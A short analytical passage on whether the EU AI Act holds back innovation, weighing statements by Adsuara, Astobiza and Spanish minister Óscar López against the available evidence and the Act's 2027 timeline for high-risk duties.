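Adsuara has made no traceable statement on whether the AI Act holds back innovation. The closest is the remark in the 2020 Telos essay, written before the Act, about not blocking the technology's development. Astobiza told the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía in December 2023 that excessive regulation was leaving Europe behind, and noted that all the large digital companies were American. The minutes record no evidence that regulation was the cause, although he also told the council that public policy should rest on evidence and not intuition. The AI Act was not yet in force, so it can't explain that gap, though older rules might. Óscar López, the minister responsible for the Spanish bill, took the opposite view in May 2026. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, he said that Spain is the best example that regulation and innovation do not compete, and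 cited its high international rankings in both adopting and regulating AI. But a country can do well in both for unrelated reasons, and most of the Act's costly duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to measure their effect.
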